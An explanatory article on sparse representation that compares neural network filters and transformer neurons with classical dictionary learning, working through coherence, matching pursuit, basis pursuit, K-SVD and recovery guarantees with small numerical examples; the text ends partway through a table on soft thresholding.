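# Sparse, redundant and orthogonal representations in neural networks: learned filters compared with classical dictionary methods

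## What are filters, atoms and sparse codes?

In signal processing, sparse representation describes a signal, such as a sound or an image, as a sum of a few building blocks called atoms. The atoms come from a collection called a dictionary. A sparse code lists how much of each atom the signal contains, and most of its entries are zero. Karimi (2019) traces the history of these dictionaries in *Sparse and redundant signal representations for x-ray computed tomography*. Engineers took up the Fourier transform, which builds signals out of sine waves, in the 1960s. Wavelets, which are short localised waves, came later, followed by dictionaries that an algorithm learns from examples. Karimi dates modern dictionary learning to a paper by Olshausen and Field, who learned atoms from small patches of natural images.

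A trained neural network also contains large sets of vectors that an algorithm has fitted to data. Each unit compares its input with one such vector, called its filter. Many papers call the filters atoms and the units' outputs a code. This comparison holds only in some respects, and identifying them takes a little linear algebra.

### Signals, inner products and bases

A signal is a vector, or list of numbers. For example, a grey-scale image patch of 8 × 8 pixels becomes a vector of 64 entries, which is a point in 64-dimensional space. The numbers inside a network at a given moment also form a signal.

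The inner product measures how similar two vectors are. To compute it, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

⟨y, d⟩ = y₁d₁ + y₂d₂ + … + yₘdₘ

The result equals the length of y times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. For two vectors of length 1, it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

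A basis of an m-dimensional space is a set of m vectors, none of which is a combination of the others. Every signal can be written as a weighted sum of the basis vectors in exactly one way, so it has exactly one code. When the basis vectors are also orthogonal and have length 1, the basis is orthonormal, and the coefficient of each vector is its inner product with the signal. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, put this in matrix form. If these basis vectors are the columns of a matrix D, then DᵀD is the identity matrix, and the code of a signal y is Dᵀy.

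The code is shorter when the basis suits the signal better. Karimi notes that a single sharp edge in an image needs many Fourier coefficients, because sine waves extend over the whole image and the edge does not. Wavelets need fewer. In *Sparse Representations*, Mallat (2009) keeps only a sixteenth of the wavelet coefficients of a 256 × 256 pixel image. Keeping those of the coarsest wavelets, which are the same selection for every image, gives a squared error of 1.4% of the image's energy (the sum of its squared values). Keeping the largest coefficients instead reduces the error to 0.5%. The largest coefficients lie near edges and textures, so the selection changes from image to image.

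### Dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions

An orthogonal set can never have more members than the space has dimensions. Sparse representation drops this limit. The model is

y = Dx

where y is a signal with m entries, D is a matrix whose n columns are the atoms, and x is the code, with n entries of which only a few differ from zero. When n is greater than m, the dictionary is overcomplete. Mallat compares it to a natural language, in which a larger vocabulary allows shorter and more precise sentences.

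A two-dimensional example shows how adding an atom can make a code sparser. In the orthonormal basis a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the signal y = (3, 4) is 3a + 4b, so its only code is (3, 4), which has two non-zero coefficients. If we add a third atom, c = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, the signal is also 5c, and the code (0, 0, 5) has only one non-zero coefficient.

Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) point out in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* that decomposition in an overcomplete dictionary is not unique. In the example, (3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t, t) is a valid code of the same signal for every number t. Setting t = 0 gives the basis code, t = 5 gives the short code (0, 0, 5), and t = 2.5 gives (1.5, 2, 2.5), which uses all three atoms. Sparse coding is the search for the code with the fewest non-zero entries. The extra atom does not help with every signal. The vector (4, 3) still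 needs two atoms because it does not lie along a, b or c. Extra atoms help when they match signals that occur in practice, which is the reason for learning them from data.

The table of inner products between all pairs of atoms, DᵀD, is the Gram matrix. With a, b and c in that order, it is

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are 1 because each atom has unit length. The other entries measure the overlap between different atoms. The largest of these in absolute value, here 0.8, is the dictionary's coherence, and many guarantees for sparse coding depend on it.

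### Synthesis and analysis

The equation y = Dx describes how to build a signal, which signal processing calls the synthesis view. The analysis view starts from the signal and takes its inner product with each of a set of vectors. The two views give the same numbers for an orthonormal basis but not for an overcomplete dictionary. For example, the inner products of (3, 4) with a, b and c are 3, 4 and 5. All three are non-zero, although the sparsest code is (0, 0, 5). Using the inner products as coefficients also fails to reconstruct the signal. The sum 3a + 4b + 5c is (6, 8), twice the original, because 3a + 4b and 5c each equal (3, 4).

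Nam, Davies and colleagues (2011), in *The Cosparse Analysis Model and Algorithms*, studied the difference between the analysis and synthesis models in detail. The analysis vectors are the rows of a matrix Ω, and a signal y is sparse in the analysis sense when Ωy has many zeros. The two models are equivalent when the dictionary D is square and invertible and Ω is its inverse. Otherwise they generally describe different families of signals. An overcomplete set of p analysis vectors in general position cannot give a very sparse result, because at least p − m of the inner products are nonzero for any nonzero signal. Nam and colleagues also point out that researchers often try to show that signals have sparse codes by applying a transform and observing that most of the outputs are close to zero. When the transform is overcomplete, this is a mistake, because the observation supports the analysis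 model but does not test the synthesis model.

The difference also appears in image models. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (2020) compared filters from a convolutional network with similar-looking atoms from a sparse coding model, using one red and one blue diagonal line from each. On a sample image, the network's filters responded broadly, and both responded in much the same way to areas of fine detail. The sparse coding atoms responded only where the image closely matched them and gave exactly zero elsewhere. One image and a few filters picked by eye are weak evidence about networks in general, but the arithmetic predicts this contrast. A filter's response is a plain inner product, which doesn't depend on the other filters, whereas sparse coding atoms compete to represent the signal, so once c has accounted for it, nothing is left for a and b to represent.

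### What the units of a network compute

A network layer starts from the analysis side. Each unit takes the inner product of its input y with its weight vector w, adds a constant b called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most familiar such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

activation = max(⟨w, y⟩ + b, 0)

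Suppose a layer has a, b and c as its filters and every unit has a bias of −4.5. For the input (3, 4), the sums are −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the activations are 0, 0 and 0.5. The bias acts as a threshold and makes the output sparse. Here the only nonzero activation belongs to c, the atom the sparse code uses, but the activation is 0.5 and the coefficient in the sparse code is 5.

In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, each filter covers only a small window. The layer applies the same weights at every position, and the results form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, write this as multiplication by a matrix with one column for every filter at every shift. If a layer applies 64 filters at every pixel of a grey-scale image, the matrix has 64 times as many columns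 as the image has pixels, so it is heavily overcomplete as a dictionary. In deeper layers, each filter also spans all the maps of the previous layer, so its weights can no longer be viewed directly as a picture.

Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe each layer as making two additions to this vector. The first comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and the second from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The stream at any depth is thus the initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Leaving out a rescaling step, the standard MLP adds

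W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the current stream vector, σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. The intermediate vector σ(W₁h + b₁) is typically much longer than h, and its entries are the activations of the MLP neurons.

Each MLP neuron therefore has two weight vectors. Its row of W₁ is a filter, which the layer compares with the stream. Its column of W₂ is more like an atom, because the layer adds it to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. The two vectors need not be alike. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses both kinds of vector to trace which components in different layers are connected through the stream. Many current models use gated MLPs, which have a third vector per neuron. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the formula, in which the activation is the product of two terms, each computed from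 its own inner product with h. In these models, "the filter of a neuron" is ambiguous unless a paper specifies which vector.

The entries of the residual stream are also units, but they differ from MLP neurons. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). The axes of the residual stream are not wholly arbitrary, even though it has no such step. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of 12 language models. They matched single units of one model with single units of another by their correlation over 627 sentences, then rotated the axes at random and matched again. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs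 of models.

### Sparsity, redundancy, orthogonality and correlation

Four properties recur in comparisons between networks and dictionaries. Sparsity means that only a few units, or a few entries of a code, are active on a given input. Redundancy can refer to at least three kinds of duplication: more atoms than dimensions, filters that are linear combinations of other filters, and units whose activations are correlated. Orthogonality means that the inner product of any two different filters is zero, so the Gram matrix is diagonal. Correlation between units means that their activations rise and fall together over a set of inputs.

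Sparsity and correlation describe activations, so they can change when the data change, whereas orthogonality describes weights, so one can check it without running the network. If C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the covariance between the responses of two filters w₁ and w₂, before bias and ReLU, is w₁ᵀCw₂. This matches the inner product of the filters only in special cases, such as when the input entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For example, the filters a and b are orthogonal, but their responses are identical when the two input entries are always equal. The filters a and c overlap by 0.6, but their responses are uncorrelated if the two input entries have equal variance and a correlation of −0.75.

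Papers do not always distinguish between filters' weights and their activations. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020) measures what it calls filter correlation by the cosine between filters' weights, and treats low values as a sign of reduced redundancy. A low cosine shows that two filters point in different directions, but not whether the units respond to different images. Determining that requires comparing their activations.

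### Why the vocabulary matters for interpretation

Interpretability researchers want to explain what a model does from its internal state. This would be easiest if each unit stood for one concept and only a few units were active at a time, because a short list of concepts would then describe the state of a layer. But Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Many researchers therefore study features instead of neurons. They take each feature to be a direction in activation space that stands for a single concept, and they model the activation vector as a weighted sum of features.

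*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that sparse dictionary learning originally treated biological neurons as the sparse factors behind images. Interpretability research applies the synthesis equation differently, treating neurons' activations as the signal and looking for the factors behind them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few atoms. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as learning a pair of dictionaries, an encoder that compares the activation with one set of vectors and a decoder that rebuilds it from another. Another line of research treats a network's own filters as the dictionary.

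Each of the four properties affects how well a researcher can explain a network or intervene on it. When activity is sparse, an explanation needs to cover only a few units. Duplicated units can spread one concept over several places. Correlated units are hard to tell apart by observation because an effect of one looks like an effect of the other. Overlap matters most for interventions. Adding t times a direction d to an activation vector changes the response of a filter w by t⟨w, d⟩, which is zero only if w and d are orthogonal.

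The choice between neurons and learned directions remains open. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers have not explored neurons enough to know how much sparse autoencoders add, and that they should compare every new dictionary method with neurons. For de Varda and colleagues, the right method also depends on whether a model's axes carry meaning. If the axes were arbitrary, studying a single unit would reveal no more than studying a random direction, but if they do carry meaning, methods that ignore them miss part of the structure.

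## How do classical methods find a dictionary, and when can they be trusted?

Classical dictionary learning alternates between two steps. It looks for a sparse code for every signal while the dictionary is fixed, then improves the atoms while the codes are fixed. The theory is better developed for the coding step, where the guarantees depend mainly on how much the atoms overlap.

As before, a signal y = Dx has m entries and the dictionary D has n atoms. A code x is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero.

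### Why exact sparse coding is hard

The direct way to find the sparsest code is to try each atom alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on until a set can rebuild the signal. This soon becomes infeasible, because a dictionary of 16,384 atoms has more than 10⁹⁹ different sets of 32.

A cleverer search is unlikely to work in every case, because sparse coding is NP-hard. A method that solved every instance in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size) could be used to solve every problem in the class called NP in polynomial time, and nobody knows of such a method. NGuyen, Soussen and colleagues, in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, attribute the proof to Natarajan in 1995 and to Davis and colleagues in 1997.

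The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, one of the hardest problems in NP. Given m elements and a list of triplets, the problem is to decide whether some of the triplets together contain every element exactly once. The proof turns this into sparse coding by making each triplet an atom, with a 1 for each of its three elements and 0 elsewhere, and using a signal of m ones. With six elements and the triplets {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the atoms are (1,1,1,0,0,0), (0,0,1,1,1,0) and (0,0,0,1,1,1), and the first and last add up to the signal. Each atom has three non-zero entries, so m/3 atoms can cover all m entries only if their triplets do not overlap. A code with m/3 non-zero entries therefore exists exactly when an exact cover exists.

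The coefficients in this construction are all 0 or 1, so, as NGuyen and colleagues point out, the problem stays NP-hard when the code may not contain negative numbers, as with the output of a ReLU. In the lecture *Algorithms for sparse analysis*, Gilbert notes that even getting within a fixed factor of the smallest possible error is NP-hard in general. If k atoms can rebuild the signal exactly, the smallest error is zero, and so is any multiple of it, so the approximation would have to be exact too.

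These results concern the worst case over all dictionaries and signals, and Gilbert notes that natural dictionaries are far from arbitrary. The problem is trivial for an orthonormal basis, because the best approximation with k atoms uses those with the k largest inner products with the signal. Practical algorithms extend this method to dictionaries whose atoms are not all orthogonal.

### Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit

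Matching pursuit builds a code one atom at a time. It keeps a residual r, the part of the signal that the code does not yet account for, which at the start is the whole signal. At each step it computes the inner product of r with every atom, picks the atom dⱼ for which this is largest in absolute value, adds ⟨r, dⱼ⟩ to that atom's coefficient, and updates the residual:

r ← r − ⟨r, dⱼ⟩dⱼ

It stops after a chosen number of steps or when the residual is small enough.

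The atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8) from the previous section show how overlap can make matching pursuit use more atoms than necessary. For the signal (3, 4), it picks c with coefficient 5, which reproduces the signal exactly. For (4, 3), the inner products with a, b and c are 4, 3 and 4.8, so it again picks c. The residual is (1.12, −0.84), and two more steps add 1.12a and −0.84b. The resulting code, (1.12, −0.84, 4.8), is exact but uses three atoms, while 4a + 3b uses only two.

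Subtracting 4.8c changed the inner product with a from 4 to 4 − 4.8 × 0.6 = 1.12, and the one with b from 3 to 3 − 4.8 × 0.8 = −0.84. The factors 0.6 and 0.8 are entries of the Gram matrix, which holds the inner products between atoms. If the atoms had been orthogonal, choosing one would have left the others' inner products unchanged. The same arithmetic makes the method fast. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes the Gram matrix once and then updates the inner products by vector additions, which typically brings the coding time below a millisecond per signal, even for large dictionaries.

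Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) chooses atoms in the same way, but after each choice it refits the coefficients of all atoms chosen so far by least squares. For (4, 3), it picks c, then a, and after these two steps the refit gives 1.75a + 3.75c, which equals (4, 3) exactly. The refit also makes the residual orthogonal to every chosen atom, so OMP never picks the same atom twice.

However, refitting the coefficients does not replace a badly chosen atom. For example, a dictionary might contain the atoms a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and e = (0.7, 0.7, 0.14). The signal a + b has an inner product of 1 with a, 1 with b and 1.4 with e, so OMP chooses e first. If it stops after two steps, it returns e and either a or b, which leaves an error, even though a and b together would rebuild the signal exactly.

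### Basis pursuit and the lasso

Another approach keeps all the atoms in play at once and changes the quantity to minimise. The number of non-zero coefficients is awkward because it jumps whenever a coefficient reaches zero. The L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, is its usual replacement:

minimise |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| subject to Dx = y

Chen, Donoho and Saunders named this method basis pursuit. It is a linear program, so standard solvers can handle it efficiently. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* uses it instead of the intractable count to work out which genes regulate which.

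The signal (3, 4) shows why minimising the L1 norm favours zeros. Its codes are (3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t, t). Their L1 norm falls as 7 − 0.4t between t = 0 and t = 5, then rises, so the minimum is at t = 5, which gives the sparse code (0, 0, 5). Minimising the sum of squares instead gives t = 2.5 and the code (1.5, 2, 2.5), which has no zeros. The L1 norm consists of straight pieces that meet where some coefficient is zero, so its minimum tends to lie at such a point. The sum of squares is smooth, so its minimum has no such tendency.

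Real signals contain noise, and an exact fit would use atoms to reproduce it. The lasso therefore allows some error and minimises

½‖y − Dx‖² + β(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector and a larger β gives a sparser code. *Towards understanding residual and dilated dense neural networks via convolutional sparse coding* gives a popular way to solve it, iterative soft thresholding. Each round computes the residual y − Dx, takes its inner product with every atom, and adds a fraction 1/L of the result to the code, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. It then moves every coefficient towards zero by β/L, and sets to exactly zero any that would cross it.

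The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that it doesn't set to zero. With β = 0.5, the lasso code of (3, 4) is (0, 0, 4.5), which uses the right atom but gives it too small a coefficient. A common remedy is to use the lasso only to choose the atoms and then refit their coefficients by least squares.

### Learning the atoms with K-SVD

All of these methods take the dictionary as given. In *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling*, Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad consider the choice of dictionary crucial to whether sparse modelling works.

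K-SVD (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) is the standard algorithm for learning a dictionary from examples. Given training signals as the columns of a matrix Y, it looks for a dictionary D and a matrix of codes X that make the squared error ‖Y − DX‖² small. Each code can have at most k non-zero entries, and every atom must have length 1.

In the coding step, K-SVD holds D fixed and codes every signal, for example with OMP. It then updates the atoms one by one. To update atom dⱼ, it takes only the signals whose codes use dⱼ and subtracts the other atoms' contributions from each. The remainders form the columns of a matrix, and K-SVD finds the single direction that best fits them with a singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD writes the matrix as a sum of layers, each a column times a row, with the largest layer first. K-SVD takes the column of the largest layer, scaled to length 1, as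 the new atom and the matching row as its new coefficients.

Suppose the current atom is (0, 1) and three signals use it. Subtracting the other atoms' contributions leaves the remainders (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2). All three lie on one line, so the new atom is (0.447, 0.894), its coefficients are 2.236, 4.472 and −2.236, and the error for these signals falls to zero. Real remainders do not lie exactly on one line, so the SVD finds the direction with the least total squared error. The update leaves out signals that do not use the atom, so zeros in the codes remain zeros.

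K-SVD's atom updates never increase the error, but the algorithm may not find the best dictionary, because different starting points can lead to different results and the coding step is approximate. The original algorithm is also slow on large data. Valentin and colleagues adapted it to language model activations by updating atoms in parallel batches. They found that K-SVD by default learns dictionaries with highly coherent atoms, which matters because the main guarantee for sparse coding requires low coherence.

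### When a sparse code is unique and recoverable

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad show in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* that, under conditions that are easy to check, the sparsest code can be unique and an efficient method can find it.

Whether a sparse code is unique depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If a signal had two different k-sparse codes, their difference z would have at most 2k non-zero entries and satisfy Dz = 0, so some set of at most 2k atoms would be linearly dependent (Lu, 2026, *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*). Every k-sparse code is therefore unique exactly when the spark is larger than 2k. The spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most m + 1, since no more than m vectors can be linearly independent in m dimensions.

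Unfortunately, computing the spark is at least as hard as sparse coding itself. The coherence μ, the largest overlap between two atoms, takes only one pass over the Gram matrix, and it gives the best-known guarantee. If a signal has a code with k non-zero entries and

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then no other code of that signal is as sparse, and both OMP and basis pursuit find it. Tropp, in *Greed is Good*, showed that a single condition covers both methods.

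The proof of uniqueness needs only a few lines. Take the vector z from above and let zᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Since Dz = 0, its inner product with the atom dᵢ is also zero, so zᵢ has to cancel what the other atoms contribute. There are at most 2k − 1 of these, each with a coefficient no larger than |zᵢ| and an overlap no larger than μ. Hence

|zᵢ| ≤ (2k − 1)μ|zᵢ|

and (2k − 1)μ must be at least 1. If k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, then (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, which is a contradiction.

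A similar argument shows that OMP picks a correct atom. Let A be the absolute value of the largest coefficient in the true code. The inner product of the signal with that coefficient's atom is at least A(1 − (k − 1)μ) in absolute value, because each of the other k − 1 atoms can reduce it by at most Aμ. For an atom outside the code, the inner product is at most Akμ in absolute value. The first bound is larger than the second exactly when (2k − 1)μ < 1, which is the same condition as before. After the refit, the residual is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument applies again at each step until OMP has found them all. In the example where OMP failed, the coherence was 0.7, so the guarantee covered only k = 1.

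For basis pursuit, every other exact code equals the true one plus some z with Dz = 0. By the same cancellation argument, each entry of z has magnitude at most μ/(1 + μ) times the L1 norm of z. Under the condition on k, any k entries therefore make up less than half of that norm. Adding z to the true code can reduce the code's L1 norm only at the k positions where the code is non-zero. The reduction there is less than half the L1 norm of z, and the increase elsewhere is more than half. The true code therefore has the smallest L1 norm.

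### Five atoms in a plane

Five unit vectors in a plane, 72 degrees apart, make a small test case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pentagon to show how a network could store five features in two dimensions. Neighbouring atoms have an inner product of cos 72° = 0.309, and the others have cos 144° = −0.809, so the coherence is 0.809. The guarantee therefore requires k < (1 + 1.236)/2 = 1.118, so it covers only one atom at a time.

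In this case the guarantee is no stricter than it needs to be. Atoms 1 and 3 lie symmetrically on either side of atom 2, and their sum is 0.618 times atom 2. The codes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.618, 0, 0, 0) therefore describe the same signal. A sparse coding method returns the second because it uses one atom instead of two. If the signal came from atoms 1 and 3, that answer is wrong, and no method can detect the mistake from the signal alone. Requiring non-negative coefficients doesn't help, because both codes already meet that requirement.

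Arranging the five atoms differently would not help either. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark cannot exceed 3 and codes with two atoms cannot all be unique. Guaranteeing unique codes with more atoms per signal requires more dimensions.

### The Welch bound and a language model's width

The Welch bound says how low the coherence of an overcomplete dictionary can be:

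μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

Many papers on language models write d for the dimension and m for the number of atoms, so the bound becomes √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

The bound follows from summing the squared overlaps between atoms. The Gram matrix of n unit-length atoms has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are non-zero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is therefore at least n²/m, and it equals the sum of all squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes n, so the squares of the other n(n − 1) entries add up to at least n(n − m)/m. The largest squared overlap is at least the average of these squares, and so at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

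Lu shows that a dictionary attains the Welch bound only if it is an equiangular tight frame. Equiangular means every pair of atoms has the same absolute inner product. Tight means the atoms cover all directions evenly, so the squared inner products of any unit vector with all the atoms add up to n/m. Three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees form such a frame, with a coherence of 0.5. The pentagon is tight but not equiangular, and its coherence of 0.809 is above the Welch bound of 0.612, although it is the lowest possible for five vectors in a plane. Equiangular tight frames exist only for certain combinations of m and n. Other large dictionaries come close to the bound, such as the Kerdock codes listed by Gilbert, which have m² atoms and a coherence of 1/√m.

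The numbers are discouraging for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google whose activations have 2,304 entries. The table shows the best case, which assumes a dictionary could attain the Welch bound.

| Atoms | Lowest possible coherence | Largest k with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.0138 | 36 |
| 16,384 | 0.0193 | 26 |
| 65,536 | 0.0205 | 24 |

Quadrupling the dictionary from 4,096 to 16,384 atoms lowers the guaranteed number from 36 to 26. Adding more atoms barely lowers it further, because the Welch bound never exceeds 1/√2304 = 1/48. Valentin and colleagues conclude more generally that the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dimension, so a model must be much wider than the number of features active at once.

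Ordinary dictionaries do worse than this ideal. For example, 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions form about 134 million pairs, whose inner products have mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/48. The largest inner product will be about 0.12, nearly six standard deviations from zero, so the guarantee holds only up to k = 4.

### How pessimistic the guarantee is

The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a code that violates it may still be unique and easy to find. For the same random dictionary, any 2,304 atoms are linearly independent with probability one. The spark is therefore 2,305, and every code with up to 1,152 atoms is unique, while coherence guarantees uniqueness only up to four atoms. But uniqueness does not provide a fast way to find the code, and with that many atoms a tiny amount of noise could change the answer completely.

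Some structured dictionaries come much closer to the limit. One such dictionary, for signals of 2,304 samples, has 4,608 atoms: every one-sample spike and every complex sine wave. Its coherence is 1/48, which guarantees uniqueness up to k = 24. Uniqueness fails at k = 48, because a train of 48 evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of 48 sine waves. The guarantee is therefore within a factor of two of the largest k for which uniqueness holds, and no general theorem that uses only the coherence could improve on it by much.

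Coherence is a crude measure because one overlapping pair determines it. Tropp's cumulative coherence is finer, since it measures the largest total overlap between one atom and k others. Suppose one pair of atoms overlaps by 0.4 and all other pairs by 0.01. The coherence is 0.4, and the usual guarantee stops at k = 1. Lu guarantees uniqueness when the cumulative coherences for k and k − 1 sum to less than 1. Here the sum is 0.8 + 0.01(2k − 3), so uniqueness holds up to k = 11.

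### What restricted isometry adds

The restricted isometry property looks at whole groups of atoms. A dictionary has it at order k, with a constant δₖ below 1, if

(1 − δₖ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖x‖²

for every k-sparse code x. An orthonormal basis preserves lengths exactly and has δₖ = 0. A small δₖ means that any k atoms taken together behave almost like an orthonormal set, even though the dictionary as a whole is overcomplete.

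If δ₂ₖ is below 1, two different k-sparse codes cannot produce the same signal, because their difference is 2k-sparse and D cannot map it to zero. This also limits the effect of noise. If two k-sparse codes both fit a noisy signal to within an error ε, the signals they produce differ by at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ). Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) explain in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that sparse coding is unstable in general, and that stability requires both a sparse enough code and a favourable dictionary.

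Coherence sets an upper limit on the constant, δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ, which we can use to calculate how stable the codes are. For an ideal dictionary of 16,384 atoms at Gemma's width, two codes with 10 atoms each can differ by at most 2.5ε. With 26 atoms each, the last case the guarantee covers, the limit rises to about 16ε, so a code can be unique but still too sensitive to noise to be of much use.

The larger gain comes from dictionaries whose overlaps partly cancel. The limit (k − 1)μ assumes that all overlaps are as large as the largest one and add up without cancelling, but in a random dictionary most are far smaller and their signs are mixed. In guarantees based on coherence, the width that suffices for k atoms grows roughly with k². Shi and colleagues report that with a random dictionary and sparse optimisation, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough, so doubling k requires only about twice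 the width.

This result is hard to apply to a learned dictionary. The result for random dictionaries holds with high probability over the random draw, but learned atoms are not random. Checking the property directly would mean examining every set of k atoms. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" and suggest restricted isometry as a more nuanced measure for transformer activations. Near-duplicate atoms are a problem under either measure, though. For unit-length atoms, δ₂ equals the coherence, and δₖ never falls as k grows, so a single pair with an overlap of 0.99 raises both measures to at least 0.99. Such a pair has little effect on signals that use neither atom, but a guarantee for all sparse signals must also cover the signals that use them.

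### What it takes to learn the dictionary as well

So far we have assumed that the true dictionary is known. When a method has to learn both the dictionary D and the codes X, the data alone do not determine them, because for any invertible matrix A, the dictionary DA with the codes A⁻¹X produces exactly the same signals. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, since A⁻¹X is usually dense. It does not rule out reordering the atoms or flipping their signs, but these changes are harmless.

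Sparsity is not always enough to recover the original atoms. If the atoms a and b from the earlier example appear together in every signal and in equal amounts, a single atom, (0.707, 0.707), describes the data with half as many coefficients. A learning method that favors sparsity will learn this atom instead of a and b, however much data of the same kind it receives. It can separate a and b only if the data include signals in which they occur apart or in varying proportions.

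*On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) gives general conditions under which the dictionary with the sparsest codes is unique and changes little under noise. Some or all of the original atoms are recoverable even if the dictionary violates the spark condition or the researcher assumes too many atoms. The tolerance for extra atoms is encouraging for neural networks, where nobody knows the right number. But the theorem concerns the dictionary with the sparsest codes, and finding it is again NP-hard.

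The amount of data matters too. Valentin and colleagues cite a result by Jung and colleagues, who assumed that the non-zero coefficients and the noise are Gaussian and derived a minimum number of samples. This minimum grows with the square of the number of atoms and shrinks as the signal-to-noise ratio rises. Under those assumptions, going from 4,096 to 16,384 atoms raises the minimum sixteenfold. There are also proofs that K-SVD-style alternating methods converge, but according to Valentin and colleagues they rest on strong assumptions that typically do not hold in practice.

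Low coherence in a learned dictionary ensures that sufficiently sparse codes are unique, but it does not show that the dictionary's atoms generated the data. For example, a random orthonormal basis has zero coherence and gives every signal exactly one code, regardless of how the signals were produced.

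## In what sense is a network layer a dictionary?

Each round of iterative soft thresholding, the lasso solver from the previous section, closely resembles a network layer. If the code must be nonnegative and the solver starts from zero, the first round is exactly a ReLU layer, with the atoms as filters and the threshold as a negative bias. Researchers have used this correspondence to apply guarantees from sparse coding to neural networks. But it holds for any set of filters, so it can't show by itself that a trained layer finds sparse codes. Whether it does depends on the overlap between filters, the sparsity of the underlying codes and the training objective.

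### From soft thresholding to the ReLU

Ba (2018), in *Deeply-Sparse Signal rePresentations (DS2P)*, derives the ReLU from a problem with a single number. Given a number z, find the x ≥ 0 that minimises

½(z − x)² + λx

where λ is the penalty on the coefficient (the β of the previous section). The slope of this expression is x − z + λ, which is zero at x = z − λ. If z − λ is negative, the expression rises over the whole allowed range, and the minimum lies at x = 0. Either way the solution is max(z − λ, 0), which is ReLU(z − λ).

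The same solution works for a whole signal y if the atoms form an orthonormal basis. Multiplying by Dᵀ then leaves lengths unchanged, so ‖y − Dx‖² equals ‖Dᵀy − x‖². The problem splits into one small problem per atom, with z equal to that atom's inner product with the signal, and the non-negative lasso code is

x = ReLU(Dᵀy − λ)

This is a layer with the atoms as filters and a bias of −λ for every unit. Real layers usually have a different bias for each unit, which corresponds to a separate penalty for each atom. A positive bias also fits the formula, but as a negative penalty, which favours activity instead of sparsity.

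The ReLU never outputs a negative coefficient. Papyan and colleagues point out that this does not limit what a dictionary can describe. If the dictionary contains −d alongside every atom d, a positive coefficient on −d can replace a negative coefficient on d.

### Two overlapping atoms

When atoms overlap, the problem no longer splits into separate parts, and the solver needs several rounds. Each round computes

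x ← ReLU(x + γDᵀ(y − Dx) − γλ)

where γ is the step size. Starting from x = 0 with γ = 1, the first round is the layer above.

The atoms a = (1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8) from the first section have an inner product of 0.6. Suppose the signal is a itself, so the correct code uses only a. Let λ = 0.3 and γ = 1.

| Pass | Residual y − Dx | Before the threshold | Code for (a, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.3) |
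| 2 | (0.12, −0.24) | (0.82, 0.18) | (0.52, 0) |
| 3 | (0.48, 0) | (1, 0.288) | (0.7, 0) |
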